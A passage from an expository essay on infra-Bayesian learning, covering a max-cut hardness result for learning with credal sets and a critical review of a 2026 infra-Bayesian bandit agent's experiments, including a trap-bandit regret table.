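The first row is probably the most damaging. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the average outcome is a list of probabilities, and such lists form a simplex. The blood-group example and most textbook examples of credal sets have this form. A learner with few arms can still use EXP3, but with a continuum of arms, no efficient method exists for the general case unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, possibly a randomized one.

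The hardness proof for the cube uses a known NP-hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each coordinate of an arm stands for one point and is 1 if the point is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The hypothesis ties part of the average outcome to the differences between linked points. The adversary controls the one remaining coordinate of the outcome, which is the reward. Because the outcome must stay inside a ball, larger differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward.

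When three points are all linked to one another, putting them all in one group gives a worst-case reward of −1. Putting one point in its own group cuts two links and raises the worst case to −0.972. The best arm is therefore the best division of the network. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, so checking every corner quickly becomes infeasible as n grows.

In this example, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. An efficient learner would solve that problem too, because we could run it in a simulated game where the adversary always picks the worst outcome, then take the arm it played in a randomly chosen round. If the learner's regret is low, that arm is probably close to optimal. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a class in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

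These are worst-case results, and small problems can be manageable without a general algorithm. The traffic example falls outside the efficient case because its arms and outcomes fill boxes and its reward isn't linear, but it has so few dimensions that a computer could probably search a fine grid of settings. The results are more discouraging for a learner that turned to partial hypotheses because the world was too complicated to model. It doesn't have to describe the whole world, but it may still be unable to compute the best response to the part it describes.

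### A first infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It handles only problems without states, such as bandits, and small classes of hypotheses. Its beliefs are sets of affine measures (scaled probability distributions with offsets), which the infra-Bayesian update uses. The agent stores only the corners of each set, which is enough because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new corners.

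The first experiment checked that the agent behaves like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single affine measure. The two agents' results were identical in four two-armed bandits.

The second used the intervals from earlier, 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The agent knew the intervals and always pulled arm 2, so its regret against the better arm could reach 0.3 per round. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians that were certain of one corner of the allowed region. A Bayesian certain that arm 1 is better can have a regret of 0.5 per round. But as they acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2. The result shows that a badly chosen prior can lead to high regret, but not that a single prior has to do worse than a set.

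Aryal and colleagues defend the infra-Bayesian agent's refusal to switch to arm 1, however high that arm's past rewards, by arguing that an adversary might be luring the agent. EXP3 is a better compromise in a long game. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret against the better arm is at most about 312, so its average reward is at least 0.369 per round in the worst case. If arm 1 continues to average 0.7, EXP3 averages at least 0.669, while the infra-Bayesian agent may average only 0.4.

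Another test of the agent used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy in advance and made the best choice at every level of accuracy.

In the trap bandit, the most informative experiment, one arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world nothing else happens. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of yielding 1 also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the two kinds of world and prepared for the worse one. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability of either 99 percent or 1 percent. One Bayesian agent always chose the arm with the highest expected reward, and another used posterior sampling. The table lists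 their total regret relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
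| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than the one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian with the right prior.

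The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of disaster. Each such pull then adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once in a risky world. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling it because it could learn that the world was risky only from a disaster, and the first disaster takes 100 pulls on average. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it chose that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

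With these numbers, a Bayesian who had worked out which arm paid better would avoid that arm if it put the probability of a risky world above 4 percent. A prior of 5 percent would therefore have made it cautious, even though the true share of risky worlds was 99 percent. The Bayesian failed in the experiment because its prior was only 1 percent. If we treat the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian with that prior when more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. A designer who is unsure whether the share is 1 percent or 20 percent might reasonably prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, but could also give a Bayesian agent a more cautious prior.

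The agent is cautious because its single set contains both the safe and risky worlds, as in the meteor example. If it had a prior over laws instead, it would also choose the higher-reward arm when the law that allows the trap had a weight below 4 percent. The agent has almost no regret relative to the worst-case value of its set, which is about 0.3 per round. Its regret relative to the best policy for a known safe world grows linearly with the number of rounds, and Aryal and colleagues list such linear growth among the limitations of their work.

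The test also leaves out the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve, which is how to act when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Every Bayesian agent in the test gave the risky world a positive prior probability, and the infra-Bayesian agent's set also contained the truth, so the experiment compares only how the agents respond to a bad prior. To test a missing hypothesis, the experimenters could move the trap from one arm to the other halfway through a run, without giving any agent a hypothesis in which traps move. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case calculation would then be wrong too, so it would keep pulling the arm it had correctly identified as safe before the trap moved.
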